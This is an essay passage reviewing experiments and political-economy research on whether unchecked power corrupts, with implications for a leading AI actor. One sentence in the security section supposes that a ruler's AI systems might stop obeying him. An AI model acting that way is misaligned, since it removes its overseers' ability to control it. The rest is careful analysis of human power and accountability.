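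| Power of the leader | Antisocial choices, first experiment (162 leaders) | Antisocial choices, later experiment (149 leaders) |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In the later experiment, extra followers made no clear difference to how leaders shared the money, but an extra option roughly doubled the rate of antisocial choices. Giurge and colleagues had left out 14 leaders from sessions so small that participants might have guessed who was who. When the researchers included those leaders, the effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant. They suggested that leaders may behave less selfishly when they can tell who their followers are.

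So the evidence that wider options and bigger prizes lead to selfish choices is stronger than the evidence that commanding more people does. The distinction may matter less for the ruler of a country, because a ruler can spread harm over many subjects. Taking $1 billion from 100 million people, for example, costs each of them $10. If people find harm easier to excuse when it is spread thinly, having more subjects makes such a theft easier for a ruler to excuse, even if it has no other effect on him. He can't use that excuse when he has a critic tortured, because the harm falls on one person.

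Having more followers did seem to affect how leaders reasoned. After learning their role but before dividing the money, the students in Giurge and colleagues' study worked through three moral dilemmas unrelated to the game. In one, they considered whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The students rated and ranked the considerations that mattered to them. Their score was the share of weight they gave to principles such as justice and everyone's welfare, rather than to self-interest, approval or existing rules.

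Leaders with three followers scored about 6 points lower on a test of moral reasoning than leaders with one, where the standard deviation was 13. This is some of the more direct evidence that power changes people, because the leaders had power over money and the test's dilemmas were not about money. The result is also relevant to wide definitions of corruption, which include self-serving moral reasoning. But the leaders with three followers had not behaved any more selfishly in the game. Poorer reasoning was linked to selfish choices in some versions of the analysis but not in others, so the study does not establish that power corrupts conduct by first worsening moral reasoning.

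### Why much of the famous work is weak

Few experiments on power give participants actual power. Psychologists often use power priming instead. They ask participants to write about a time when they had control over someone else, then measure how the participants behave. A comparison group writes about having been under someone's control, or about an ordinary day. The method is inexpensive and doesn't require researchers to arrange real consequences.

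Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, argue that priming participants by having them write about a time they had power may also tell them what the experimenter hopes to find. Someone who has just written about bossing another person around can guess that the study is about power, and when asked about a selfish decision, she may answer as she thinks a powerful person would. Someone who wrote about what she did yesterday has no such clue, so the two groups could differ even if power has no effect. Researchers often check that the priming worked by counting references to power in the essays, but this only confirms that participants followed the instructions.

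Feeling powerful and holding power may also have different effects. *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) combined 261 results and found that the feeling explained behaviour better than the position did. Holding power made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also had a direct effect that made them more restrained. A likely reason is that real positions come with duties and consequences, while remembering a time when you had power does not. If so, priming studies exaggerate how reckless ordinary bosses become. They might better predict the behaviour of someone who feels powerful but has no duties.

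One well-known priming result has failed a large replication. In 2006 the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 42 undergraduates to write about having power or being subject to it. The students then read about a colleague who had eaten a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended, and who emailed the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. Those who had written about having power were more likely to assume the friend would see the sarcasm, which suggested that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's position.

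The difference was large, with an effect size (d) of 0.77. This means the two groups differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people at 20 universities and online. On a scale of how sincere the friend would find the message, the powerful group averaged 3.75 and the powerless group 3.80. The effect size was 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.10, which rules out anything but a trivial effect of this priming task on this measure. How much people wrote about power made no difference either.

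*Many Labs 3* tested only one of Galinsky's experiments, so it does not prove that power has no effect on people's sympathies. It does show that a striking result from 42 students can be very weak evidence. Many accounts of how power corrupts cite the 2006 paper as evidence that the powerful stop seeing other people's point of view, including the account Bendahan and colleagues gave for why c(p) should fall. The results of the money games do not depend on that explanation, because the games recorded what leaders did, not why.

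Experiments that assign people roles instead of asking them to recall memories have the same problem. The University of Colorado Boulder's *More power leads more dehumanization says CU Boulder study* (2013) describes research on about 300 students, some of whom played managers in a mock hiring exercise while others played their assistants. The students got their roles at random, which rules out selection effects. But telling students they are managers also hints at how they should behave, as it did for Kipnis's supervisors. Giurge and colleagues make this criticism of such designs in general.

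The Stanford Prison Experiment is the most famous case, but the unusual character of people who volunteer for prison studies weakens it as evidence. Philip Zimbardo, who ran it, planned for two weeks but stopped after six days, by which time guards were forcing prisoners to do push-ups and sleep on concrete. He had also acted as the prison's superintendent and briefed the guards beforehand on the atmosphere he wanted. MacLellan writes that participants behaved as they believed real guards and prisoners would, which means they were playing a part. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how power affects people who are not acting.

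The experiment also had no comparison group of guards who had less power or had to answer to someone, so it could not show which feature of the situation produced the abuse. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* concludes that power does not corrupt everyone equally. The situation alone cannot explain such differences between guards.

Fraud is a separate reason for caution. In 2011 the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had co-written several papers on power, admitted that he had made up data. The money games do not depend on his data. But in a 2009 paper on moral reasoning, he and Joris Lammers reported that powerful people rely on rules when a decision does not affect them, but on consequences when bending the rules would benefit them. Stapel's name on a paper does not prove that its data are false, since his co-authors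 may have collected them, but it is a good reason to rely on the finding only if an independent team has repeated it.

### From the laboratory to a country

The dictator game comes closer to unchecked power than most real offices do in one respect, because the followers could not refuse, complain or find out who had taken their money. But the leaders' power was much more limited in other ways, since they could not invent new options, change the rules or stay in power after the session ended.

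They also had very little at stake. The first Swiss experiment took about 15 minutes and paid leaders between $12 and $21. The second paid them $59 on average. Someone who will take a few dollars from a classmate may still be unwilling to let a province starve. But a student risks nothing by being generous with $3, whereas a ruler who gives way to his opponents might lose his office or his life. The small sums could therefore make people look either worse or better than they would be if they ran a country.

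Money may be the wrong temptation to study. A leading AI actor with no need to steal might still want to silence critics, take revenge on old enemies, or keep control because he trusts nobody else with it. None of the money games let leaders do any of these things.

The experiments are also far too short to show the long-term effects of holding power. *Being the boss is not always good*, an LSE blog article by Foulk, describes a ten-workday field experiment with 108 managers. On half of the days, the researchers used an exercise to make the managers feel powerful, and the managers reported more abusive behaviour on those days. They kept the same jobs throughout, so the exercise changed how powerful they felt, not how much power they had. Ten workdays is a long time for an experiment on power, but monarchs and dictators have ruled for decades. An effect that appears within 15 rounds of a game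 might fade as the novelty wears off, or it might keep growing for thirty years, and the experimental results are compatible with either.

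## Conditions that restrain or worsen power-holders

The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' money games chose anonymously, answered to nobody and kept their role however they behaved. Most people with real power are watched by others who can punish them, and they may lose their position. Psychologists and economists have studied how each of these conditions, as well as moral character, affects power-holders. Someone with a decisive advantage in AI might still have an audience and a good character, and would be unusually secure, but would no longer have to answer to anyone. So it matters how much of the restraint on ordinary power-holders comes from accountability.

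### Being watched

Zhu and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found no reliable overall effect of feeling powerful on helpfulness. It also checked whether it mattered that other people could see the behaviour. Each effect compares people whom experimenters made to feel powerful with people made to feel powerless. A positive figure means that the powerful group helped, gave or cooperated more.

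| Could others see the behaviour? | Number of effects | Average effect (g) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | +0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| No | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Not specified | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |

At face value, power makes people more generous in public and possibly less generous in private, though the estimated range for the private effect just includes zero.

Both groups contain few effects. The ten visible ones come from only four papers, two of which list experiments with the same numbers of participants and the same proportions of women. Those two are probably a thesis and the article based on it, in which case the same people count twice. Excluding both leaves six effects with a simple average of about 0.62, so the public result does not depend on those two papers.

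The result for private behavior is less reliable. For five of the 13 unseen effects, the data table gives an estimate whose sign doesn't match its range. One estimate is −0.86 with a range from 0.40 to 1.32, which is impossible because an estimate must fall within its own range. The finding holds if the minus signs are right. If the ranges are right instead, the simple average of the 13 effects moves from −0.41 to +0.14, and the evidence that power makes people meaner in private disappears.

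Appeals to the giver's own benefit were also more common when giving was visible. They featured in five of the ten visible effects but only one of the 13 unseen effects, and in that one the powerful group was much more generous (+1.18). All 11 effects with such appeals averaged +0.72, while the six with appeals to altruism averaged −0.07. Powerful people may help more when they benefit from it, including by gaining a good reputation. Richer people show a similar but far weaker pattern. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* reports a correlation between social class and helpfulness of 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private.

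If reputation is the explanation, power should affect how much people care about it. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell expected powerful people to care less, since they often behave in ways that damage their reputations. They ran three studies, recording their predictions before collecting data. In the first two, the priming exercises did not make participants feel significantly more powerful. A modified exercise in the third study did, but they still found no evidence that feeling powerful changed concern for reputation in either direction. The two failed primings are also a reason to be careful with Zhu's averages, because 66 of the 106 effects came from asking people to remember or imagine having power.

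None of this research separates the wish to look good from the fear of what an audience might do. A ruler with unchecked power who behaves badly in public risks only disapproval, whereas an ordinary boss also risks complaints, resignations or dismissal. The experiments don't measure how far disapproval alone would restrain the ruler.

### Having to answer to someone

Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Masters of the Universe*, studied people investing other people's money under moral hazard, where the investor can gain from a risk while someone else bears the loss. Across three studies, power made participants more self-serving, but only when the right kind of accountability was missing.

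Pitesa and Thau distinguish between being accountable for a decision's outcome and for the procedure behind it. Having to justify the procedure reduced self-serving choices and weakened the effect of power on them. A likely reason is that a reckless gamble sometimes pays off, so an investor judged only by results can gamble and hope to win. If she also has to explain how she chose, she can't hide her recklessness as easily. By the same logic, people overseeing a leading AI actor would need to see how it makes decisions as well as how those decisions turn out.

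The best evidence from real officeholders comes from Brazil. Since the 2000 elections, Brazilian mayors have been able to serve two terms in a row but not three, so they have much less reason to think about voters in their second term than in their first. In 2003 the federal government began auditing towns picked by public lottery. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about a week in each town, checking the accounts and whether roads and schools existed. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the audit reports to calculate how much of the audited money had involved fraud, such as contracts with fake firms or payments for goods that never arrived.

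Ferraz and Finan had data on 476 municipalities. Corruption involved 5.5% of the audited money where the mayor could seek re-election and 7.4% where he could not. After adjusting for differences between the towns and mayors, they estimated the gap at 2.7 percentage points, or about $55,000 for a typical municipality. Accountability reduced corruption but did not come close to ending it, since auditors found at least one corrupt act in 79% of the municipalities.

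The lottery chose which towns were audited but didn't determine which mayors were in their second term, so the two groups of mayors might differ for other reasons. For example, towns that re-elect their mayors may tolerate more corruption. To test this, Ferraz and Finan took the 328 towns where the incumbent had run again in 2000 and estimated the gap between those where the incumbent narrowly won and those where the incumbent narrowly lost. The estimates ranged from 2.8 to 4.7 points, though some were too imprecise to rule out zero.

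Second-term mayors stole more than even those first-term mayors who had already served as mayor in the 1990s. This suggests that the gap isn't only due to having had longer to learn how to steal, which would look like a change effect. Second-term mayors were also no more prone to mismanagement that voters would hardly notice, such as storing medicine badly, though a general decline in standards should have increased that too. First-term mayors became better at winning federal grants for public works as the next election approached. Most of this suggests a release effect, in which mayors who were willing to steal all along waited until voters could no longer punish them.

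### Why good conduct under accountability proves little

Ferraz and Finan explain their result with a model adapted from the economist Timothy Besley. Some mayors are honest and others are corrupt, and voters cannot tell them apart. In each term a corrupt mayor has a chance to gain an amount r at the voters' expense. If he takes it in his first term, voters notice and remove him. If he resists, he wins a second term, which he expects to bring him μ in stolen money and E in enjoyment of office. Because these rewards lie in the future, he multiplies them by a discount factor δ, which is below 1. He therefore behaves well in his first term if

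r ≤ δ(μ + E)

and always steals in his second, when he has nothing left to lose.

Suppose r is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, so that μ is 50, E is 30 and δ is 0.9. A corrupt mayor will then pass up any opportunity worth up to 72, so 72% of corrupt mayors behave well in their first term. If half of all new mayors are corrupt, a voter who sees a clean first term should raise her estimate of the chance that the mayor is honest from 50% to only 58%.

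In this model, the better accountability works, the less we can infer about a person's character from his good conduct. Likewise, if a company or official had behaved well for years under pressure from courts, investors and rivals, that record would be evidence that the pressure worked, but only weak evidence of how they would behave without it. Real mayors are less extreme than the model, since the gap between their first and second terms is modest.

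### When one check replaces another

A larger study has since weakened the Brazilian finding. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract figures from all 2,197 reports from the 2003–2015 audits. Their measures agreed with those of human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. Mayors who could seek re-election were again less corrupt, but the difference was smaller than in the original study and statistically significant on only one of three measures.

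Dahis and colleagues confirmed the effect for 2003 and 2004, but found almost none from 2005 to 2012 and a large one again from 2013 to 2015. They tested several explanations and found no sign that second-term mayors had started behaving better to prepare for higher office. First-term mayors from the Workers' Party were more corrupt than other first-term mayors in the middle period, which may account for some of the pattern.

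The threat of prosecution is another likely cause. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk fell again for those elected in 2012. When the courts were a bigger threat to every mayor, no longer having to face voters made less difference. Ferraz and Finan had found a similar pattern across towns. The gap in corruption between first- and second-term mayors was small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, but in towns without local media, re-election incentives cut corruption by 9 percentage points.

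Another early analysis of the audits, *The corruption-enhancing role of re-election incentives?* (2009), found no evidence that hopes of re-election restrain first-term mayors. It suggests that the prospect of another term has little effect when officials can steal a lot and are unlikely to be caught. It also found that irregularities hurt a mayor's chances of re-election only if the public learned of them in an election year.

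Evidence on whether audits have lasting effects is mixed. Dahis and colleagues cite Bobonis and others (2016), who found less corruption in towns audited just before an election but no lasting improvement in later audits. They also cite Avis and others (2018), who found that an audit made legal action 20% more likely and reduced later corruption by 8%. Monitoring seems to work best when voters or courts are about to act on the findings.

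If one check can substitute for another, removing one may do little visible harm as long as another remains. A government or company that gradually escaped its checks could therefore look trustworthy until it escaped the last one. People who judged the danger by how little had gone wrong so far would underestimate it.

### Moral character

Honest leaders in the money games behaved better at the start, but their conduct worsened about as fast as anyone else's when their power grew. Research on moral identity is more encouraging. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity, but with less among people with a strong one. The researchers traced the difference to moral awareness, or noticing that a decision has a moral side. Power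 seemed to increase this awareness in people with a strong moral identity and reduce it in those with a weak one.

Power may bring out tendencies its holder already has, whether good or bad. If this holds at much higher levels of power, a ruler with a strong moral identity might behave better as others lost the ability to stop him.

In *Out of Control!?*, Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues (2015) found that a stronger moral identity protected people against the effects of power, but they did not expect power-holders' behavior to improve. They measured the moral identity of 84 Belgian students and, a day later, primed them to feel powerful or powerless. Some of the students then did a task designed to wear down their self-control, and all of them had a chance to help someone in need. The tiring task reduced helping mainly among students who felt powerful and had a weaker moral identity. A second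 study, in which colleagues rated how helpful employees were, produced a similar pattern.

The experiment has several weaknesses. It relied on priming, and the idea that such tasks use up self-control has replicated poorly. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues tried a similar exercise in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect. The measure of moral identity is also a problem. Joosten and colleagues asked students how much they agreed that being caring, fair and honest was an important part of who they were. The average answer was 6.18 out of 7, and someone one standard deviation below average still scored about 5.6, so even students with a "weak" moral identity mostly agreed with the statements. Like the dice game, the questionnaire would be easy for an ambitious candidate to fake.

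Power might also improve people by making them feel responsible. Tost and Johnson (2019) argued that having subordinates can make a person feel obliged to look after them. In one of their experiments, participants given a position of power were more prosocial than those given a powerless position, with an effect size of 0.40, according to Zhu and colleagues. For participants who only recalled having power, the effect size was 0.06.

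But each of these groups had only 71 people, and the difference between 0.40 and 0.06 could be chance. The pattern is also absent from the wider literature. Zhu and colleagues found an average effect of −0.10 in 29 comparisons where participants received a role or control over resources, and −0.03 in 66 where they were asked to recall or imagine power. Neither average differs reliably from zero, so assigning someone a powerful role does not dependably make that person feel or act responsibly.

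Some of the kindness that people attribute to power may come from status, the respect a person gets from others. Powerful people usually have both, and people may help others to gain or keep respect. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) examines behaviour that could not improve the helper's status, and reports that power promoted it more than status did. This counts against the idea that powerful people are kind only for show, and it conflicts with the negative (though doubtful) average for unseen behaviour. However, the finding concerns small acts of help, and a ruler can be generous in small things while refusing to give up any control.

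Character probably does make some difference, but nobody has shown that it keeps working as power grows.

### Security of position

Many people expect rulers to behave better once they feel safe, because they no longer need to fight off rivals. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead tested a small version of this idea in *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010). They put participants in charge of a group, some in a fixed role and others in a role they knew they could lose to another member.

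Most leaders did what was best for the group. But leaders who strongly desired to dominate others and whose position was insecure withheld useful information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member and kept a capable one from influencing the task. Leaders with little desire for dominance did none of this, even when insecure. The sabotage stopped when the group competed against a rival group, presumably because leaders then needed talented members more than they feared them.

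Secure leaders in these experiments behaved well, not just better than insecure ones, but they gave up little by doing so. Hiding information and excluding talented colleagues protect a leader's position, and a leader whose position is already safe gains nothing by doing either. Maner and Mead showed that security removes the temptation to defend one's power, but they did not test whether secure leaders would resist money, revenge or the pleasure of getting their own way.

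Feenstra and colleagues (2020) found that leaders who felt their power was unstable were less willing to share it with their subordinates, because they distrusted them. Refusing to share power is closer to the main worry about AI than stealing small sums is. But a manager who lets her staff make decisions can overrule them the next day, so a secure leader's readiness to delegate is weak evidence that she would give up the ability to take power back.

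Other experiments have produced the opposite result. Participants with power were more likely than those without it to cheat or behave unethically in other ways, but only if their power was stable. If they might lose it, the two groups behaved about equally well. Attitudes to risk seemed to explain the difference.

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of abuse. Insecure leaders have a reason to attack people who threaten them. Secure leaders have less reason to do that, but also less to lose by indulging themselves. The behavior of Brazilian mayors fits this account of secure leaders. Re-election incentives reduced corruption more where elections were competitive, and Ferraz and Finan suggest that first-term mayors with a comfortable lead could steal more and still win re-election.

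Insecurity can also encourage theft, as Ferraz and Finan acknowledge. In a rival model, politicians who doubt that they will win again take what they can while they are still in office. A small extension of the earlier formula shows when to expect each result. Let q be the chance that a corrupt ruler keeps power if he behaves well, and s the chance that he keeps it if he steals. He behaves well if

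r ≤ (q − s) × δ(μ + E)

The table uses the same invented numbers as before, so that δ(μ + E) is 72.

| Situation | Keeps power if he behaves (q) | Keeps power if he steals (s) | Corrupt rulers who behave well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters always reward honesty and punish theft | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Close election, partly decided by luck | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| Very safe seat | 95% | 85% | 7% |
| A coup is likely whatever he does | 10% | 10% | 0% |
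| Nobody can remove him | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A corrupt ruler restrains himself only to the extent that good conduct improves his chances of keeping power. He therefore has no reason to behave well if he will probably fall anyway, or if nobody can remove him. The formula leaves out honest rulers, who would behave well in every case. It also leaves out violence against rivals, which is likely to be worse under a ruler facing a coup.

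The kind of security a study tests therefore matters. In Maner and Mead's experiments, secure leaders could not lose their role to another group member, so they were unaccountable to their followers in that respect. But the experimenters still set the rules and ended the session. No experiment has given people power that was both permanent and free of outside authority. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* argues that this kind of power would bring out the good in people. The experiments support the part of that argument about fear, but they do not show that a leader with nothing to fear would resist other temptations.

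Secure power would ease a ruler's fear only if he felt secure. Feenstra and colleagues linked leaders' refusal to share power to how unstable they believed their position was, and that belief can be wrong. A ruler whose AI systems could defeat every army might still suspect his deputies, or worry that the systems would one day stop obeying him.

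## How far rulers depend on the people they rule

A ruler whom nobody can vote out or prosecute still needs other people. Farmers and factory workers produce the wealth he taxes, officials collect the taxes, and soldiers protect him. Even an entirely selfish ruler therefore has reasons to treat at least some of his subjects tolerably, but those reasons would disappear if he stopped needing anyone.

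### The stationary bandit

Like other Chinese warlords of the 1920s, Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily and pocketed much of the money. Most of his subjects apparently still preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Olson (1993) tried to explain why people would prefer a ruler who stays and keeps stealing from them to bandits who rob them and move on.

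When bandits come and go, people have little reason to produce anything worth stealing, so the bandits find little to take. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can gain more by taking only part of what people produce, because they will go on working if they can keep the rest. He also gains from preventing murder and paying for public goods, such as roads and courts, that make his subjects more productive. Olson calls this stake in their output an "encompassing interest". He compares the ruler to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle for his own benefit but still treats them better than a wolf would.

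How much such a ruler spends on public goods depends on the share of national income he takes in tax. If he takes a third of any increase, he will keep spending until the last dollar raises national income by only three dollars. Any further dollar would bring him less than a dollar in tax, even if it still made the country richer.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how this works. Let G be the ruler's spending on public goods, and let the country's output be a√G, where a measures how valuable people's work is. The square root means that each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. The ruler takes half of the output and pays for G himself, which leaves him with

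ruler's surplus = ½a√G − G

One more unit of spending brings the ruler a/(4√G) in extra tax. He stops when that equals the one unit he spends, so he chooses √G = a/4. The country as a whole gets all of the extra output rather than half, so the best level for everyone together is √G = a/2.

| Value of people's work | Who chooses the spending | Spending (G) | Output | Ruler's surplus | People keep |
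|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 20 | Selfish ruler | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| a = 20 | Best for everyone together | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| a = 2 | Selfish ruler | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a = 2 | Best for everyone together | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

When a is 20, the selfish ruler spends 25 on public goods, only a quarter of what would be best, but his subjects still keep 50. Without any public goods they would have nothing. Now suppose AI workers can do the same jobs so cheaply that people's work is worth a tenth as much to him, so a falls to 2. If he kept spending 25, his subjects would keep 5. But he cuts his spending to 0.25, and they keep 0.5. Their income falls by nine-tenths because their work is worth less, and what remains falls by another nine-tenths because the ruler responds by spending less.

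The model counts public goods only if they raise output, which is why even the best level of spending falls to 1 in the last row. A clinic for retired people adds nothing to output, so a selfish ruler in this model would never pay for it, however valuable younger people's work was. *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire, 2015) also shows that a selfish ruler does not always spend less than a kind one. When people can choose how much to work, heavy taxes can shrink the economy so badly that the selfish ruler invests more to make up for some of the loss. He still invests for the sake of what he can tax, though, so he has little reason to invest once people's work is worth almost nothing.

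Olson's theory also gives a reason to want rulers to feel secure. Suppose a herd of cattle is worth 100 and brings in 10 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last five years would collect only 50 in tax, so he gains more by seizing the herd. If he expects to last twenty years, he would collect 200, so he gains more by leaving the herd with its owner. But this gives him no reason to protect people who will produce nothing he can tax.

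Democracies should do better than even a secure autocrat, because voters earn wages as well as control taxes. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that in their model a self-interested majority that also earns income takes less from the rest of society than an autocrat would. In the toy model, a majority that receives all the tax and 60% of what people keep would get 80% of any extra output, so it would spend 64 on public goods instead of 25. If AI took over the majority's jobs, the majority would earn less in wages and lose part of the stake that makes it a better ruler than an autocrat.

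### Paying for loyalty

In these models the ruler stays in power without having to reward anyone for their support. Selectorate theory assumes instead that every leader needs supporters and must keep them from switching to a rival. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing the privileges of power. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. It might be a few generals in a military dictatorship, or millions of voters in a democracy.

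Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each $1 million. If he needs 5 million supporters, he can give each only $200, and they would probably gain more if he spent the money on policing or clean water, which would also benefit people whose support he doesn't need. So leaders who need few supporters tend to buy their support with private rewards, and leaders who need many have to govern reasonably well, whether or not they care about the public.

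A small coalition is also cheaper to keep loyal. Suppose the selectorate contains 10 million people and a rival would choose his supporters from it at random. Someone in a coalition of 1,000 who helps the rival win has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a place in the new coalition. In a coalition of 5 million, the chance is one in two. Members of the small coalition therefore stay loyal for much less than the full $1 billion, and the leader can spend the rest as he likes. The theory does not predict whether he will steal it or use it for good works.

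The theory also predicts a release effect in new autocrats, who can act on what they wanted all along once they have survived their first year or two. Bueno de Mesquita (2007) argues in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* that autocrats are most likely to lose power in that period, before their supporters trust them to keep paying, so they have a reason to behave like democrats at first.

Critics doubt that coalition size itself is what matters. Democracies have large coalitions, but they also have free newspapers, courts and opposition parties, any of which could explain why they govern better. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the 2003 book's measure of coalition size correlated at about 0.8 with democracy. The book's statistical method counted everything the two had in common as an effect of coalition size. When Clarke and Stone corrected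 this, 33 of the 70 results they checked either stopped being statistically significant or reversed direction. They also found that the book's estimate of how much the largest coalitions add to life expectancy, almost 13.5 years, was more than four times too high.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the statistical criticism and ran new tests. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, even after they controlled for other features of democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a better measure, which generally predicted government policy more accurately than eight standard measures of regime type. It also did so among non-democracies alone, which makes it harder to dismiss coalition size as another name for democracy.

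But the people who ran these later tests also invented the theory. Its concepts are also hardest to apply to dictatorships. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* calls the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule, because where formal rules for replacing the leader are missing or meaningless, it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition. The evidence makes it likely that leaders who depend on more people govern better, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much better, and it includes no ruler who depended on nobody.

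### Oil wealth as a partial test

Oil offers a rough test of what happens when a government stops needing its people's work. A few engineers can produce enormous revenue from an oil field, so a ruler who controls one can pay for his government without taxing the public much. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) examined a claim popular among Middle East specialists that oil revenue keeps countries from becoming democratic. The usual explanation is that the revenue lets the ruler keep taxes low and public spending high, which reduces the demand for democracy. He can also pay the armed forces well enough that they will put down anyone who still objects.

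Researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether oil and other natural resources make countries less democratic. Oil producers might differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, so Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time, using data that went back to 1800. They found no sign of this effect.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-analysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced worse terms on them, and began to collect the money themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the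 rate of oil producers. This timing supports the theory because it suggests that the effect depends on whether the ruler gets the money, not on whether the country has oil.

If oil money protects autocrats, they should become weaker when it runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That figure exaggerates the effect of declining oil production, since many countries without oil were also becoming more democratic. After 15 years, democracy scores were about 9 percentage points above the general trend among the 36 countries. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. Andersen and colleagues caution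 that something else that happened at around the same time in each country could explain the change, though they think that is unlikely.

Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined earlier results and found that oil went with less democracy on average, but that the link varied a lot between regions and institutions. Swenson and Schmoll's *External Actors and the Political Resource Curse* says that researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy in general, but that there is substantial evidence that it makes existing autocracies more stable. Denmark had the highest democracy score of the 36 countries in the study of declining production. So oil seems more likely to keep a dictator in power than to turn a democracy into a dictatorship. If AI revenue works the same way, its effect will depend heavily on what kind of government a country has when the money starts to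 arrive.

Unlike the ruler in the toy model, rulers of oil states also often spend generously on people whose work they hardly need. One likely reason is that those people could still rebel. Suppose staying in power is worth 1,000 to a ruler, in the same units as before, and neglecting his subjects would raise the chance of a successful revolt by 5 percentage points. He should then be willing to spend up to 50 to keep them content, even if they produce nothing. He also has to pay his soldiers, because they would serve someone else for money. Oil therefore makes a ruler much less dependent on workers, but he still needs soldiers to obey him and the public not to revolt.

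### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II ruled two countries at once, so comparing his conduct in each avoids the differences in character that complicate most comparisons between rulers. He was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, under a constitution that he complained about. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where neither a parliament nor any law limited what he did.

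Leopold has a fairly good record in Belgium. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873, and in 1886 he backed a large programme of road and railway building to reduce unemployment. An 1889 law that he supported banned the employment of children under 12 and limited older children's work to twelve hours a day, which was progressive for its time.

Leopold never visited the Congo. His regime there forced people to gather ivory and then rubber. He set quotas, and a private army called the Force Publique enforced them. Its men earned low salaries and depended on commissions for what they delivered. They beat, mutilated and killed people who fell short, and cut off hands to prove how many supposed rebels they had killed. Bueno de Mesquita puts the number of deaths at up to ten million.

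Bueno de Mesquita calls Leopold's rule of both Belgium and the Congo a nearly perfect natural experiment for selectorate theory. In Belgium, Leopold had to work with ministers who needed the support of elected politicians, while in the Congo he needed only the men with guns. His age, his upbringing or a general decline in his character over time cannot explain the difference in his conduct, because he was supporting labour laws in Belgium at the same time as he was running a system of forced labour in the Congo. His conduct under constraints, like that of Brazil's first-term mayors, was a poor guide to what he would do without them.

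But the two countries differed in more than their constitutions. Leopold acquired the Congo to make money, whereas he had inherited Belgium along with its institutions. He lived among Belgians and never had to see what his agents did to the Congolese. Like many Europeans of his time, he may also have thought that Africans mattered less. Any of these differences could have made him crueller in the Congo even if he had faced a parliament there. He may also deserve less credit for the Belgian reforms, since ministers and legislators passed them and he might not have been able to stop them. Only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote early in his reign, so even in Belgium his coalition was not very broad.

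To test whether racism explains the difference, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the independent Congo from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was Congolese, but he also relied on a small coalition, stole on a huge scale, and tortured and killed his opponents. His rule shows that a ruler can loot the Congo without being racist towards its people, but racism may still have made a difference to Leopold. Bueno de Mesquita attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths to Mobutu and millions to Leopold, and racism, distance or both could explain part of that gap. The two cases are also not independent, because Mobutu took over a country that Leopold and later the Belgian state had shaped.

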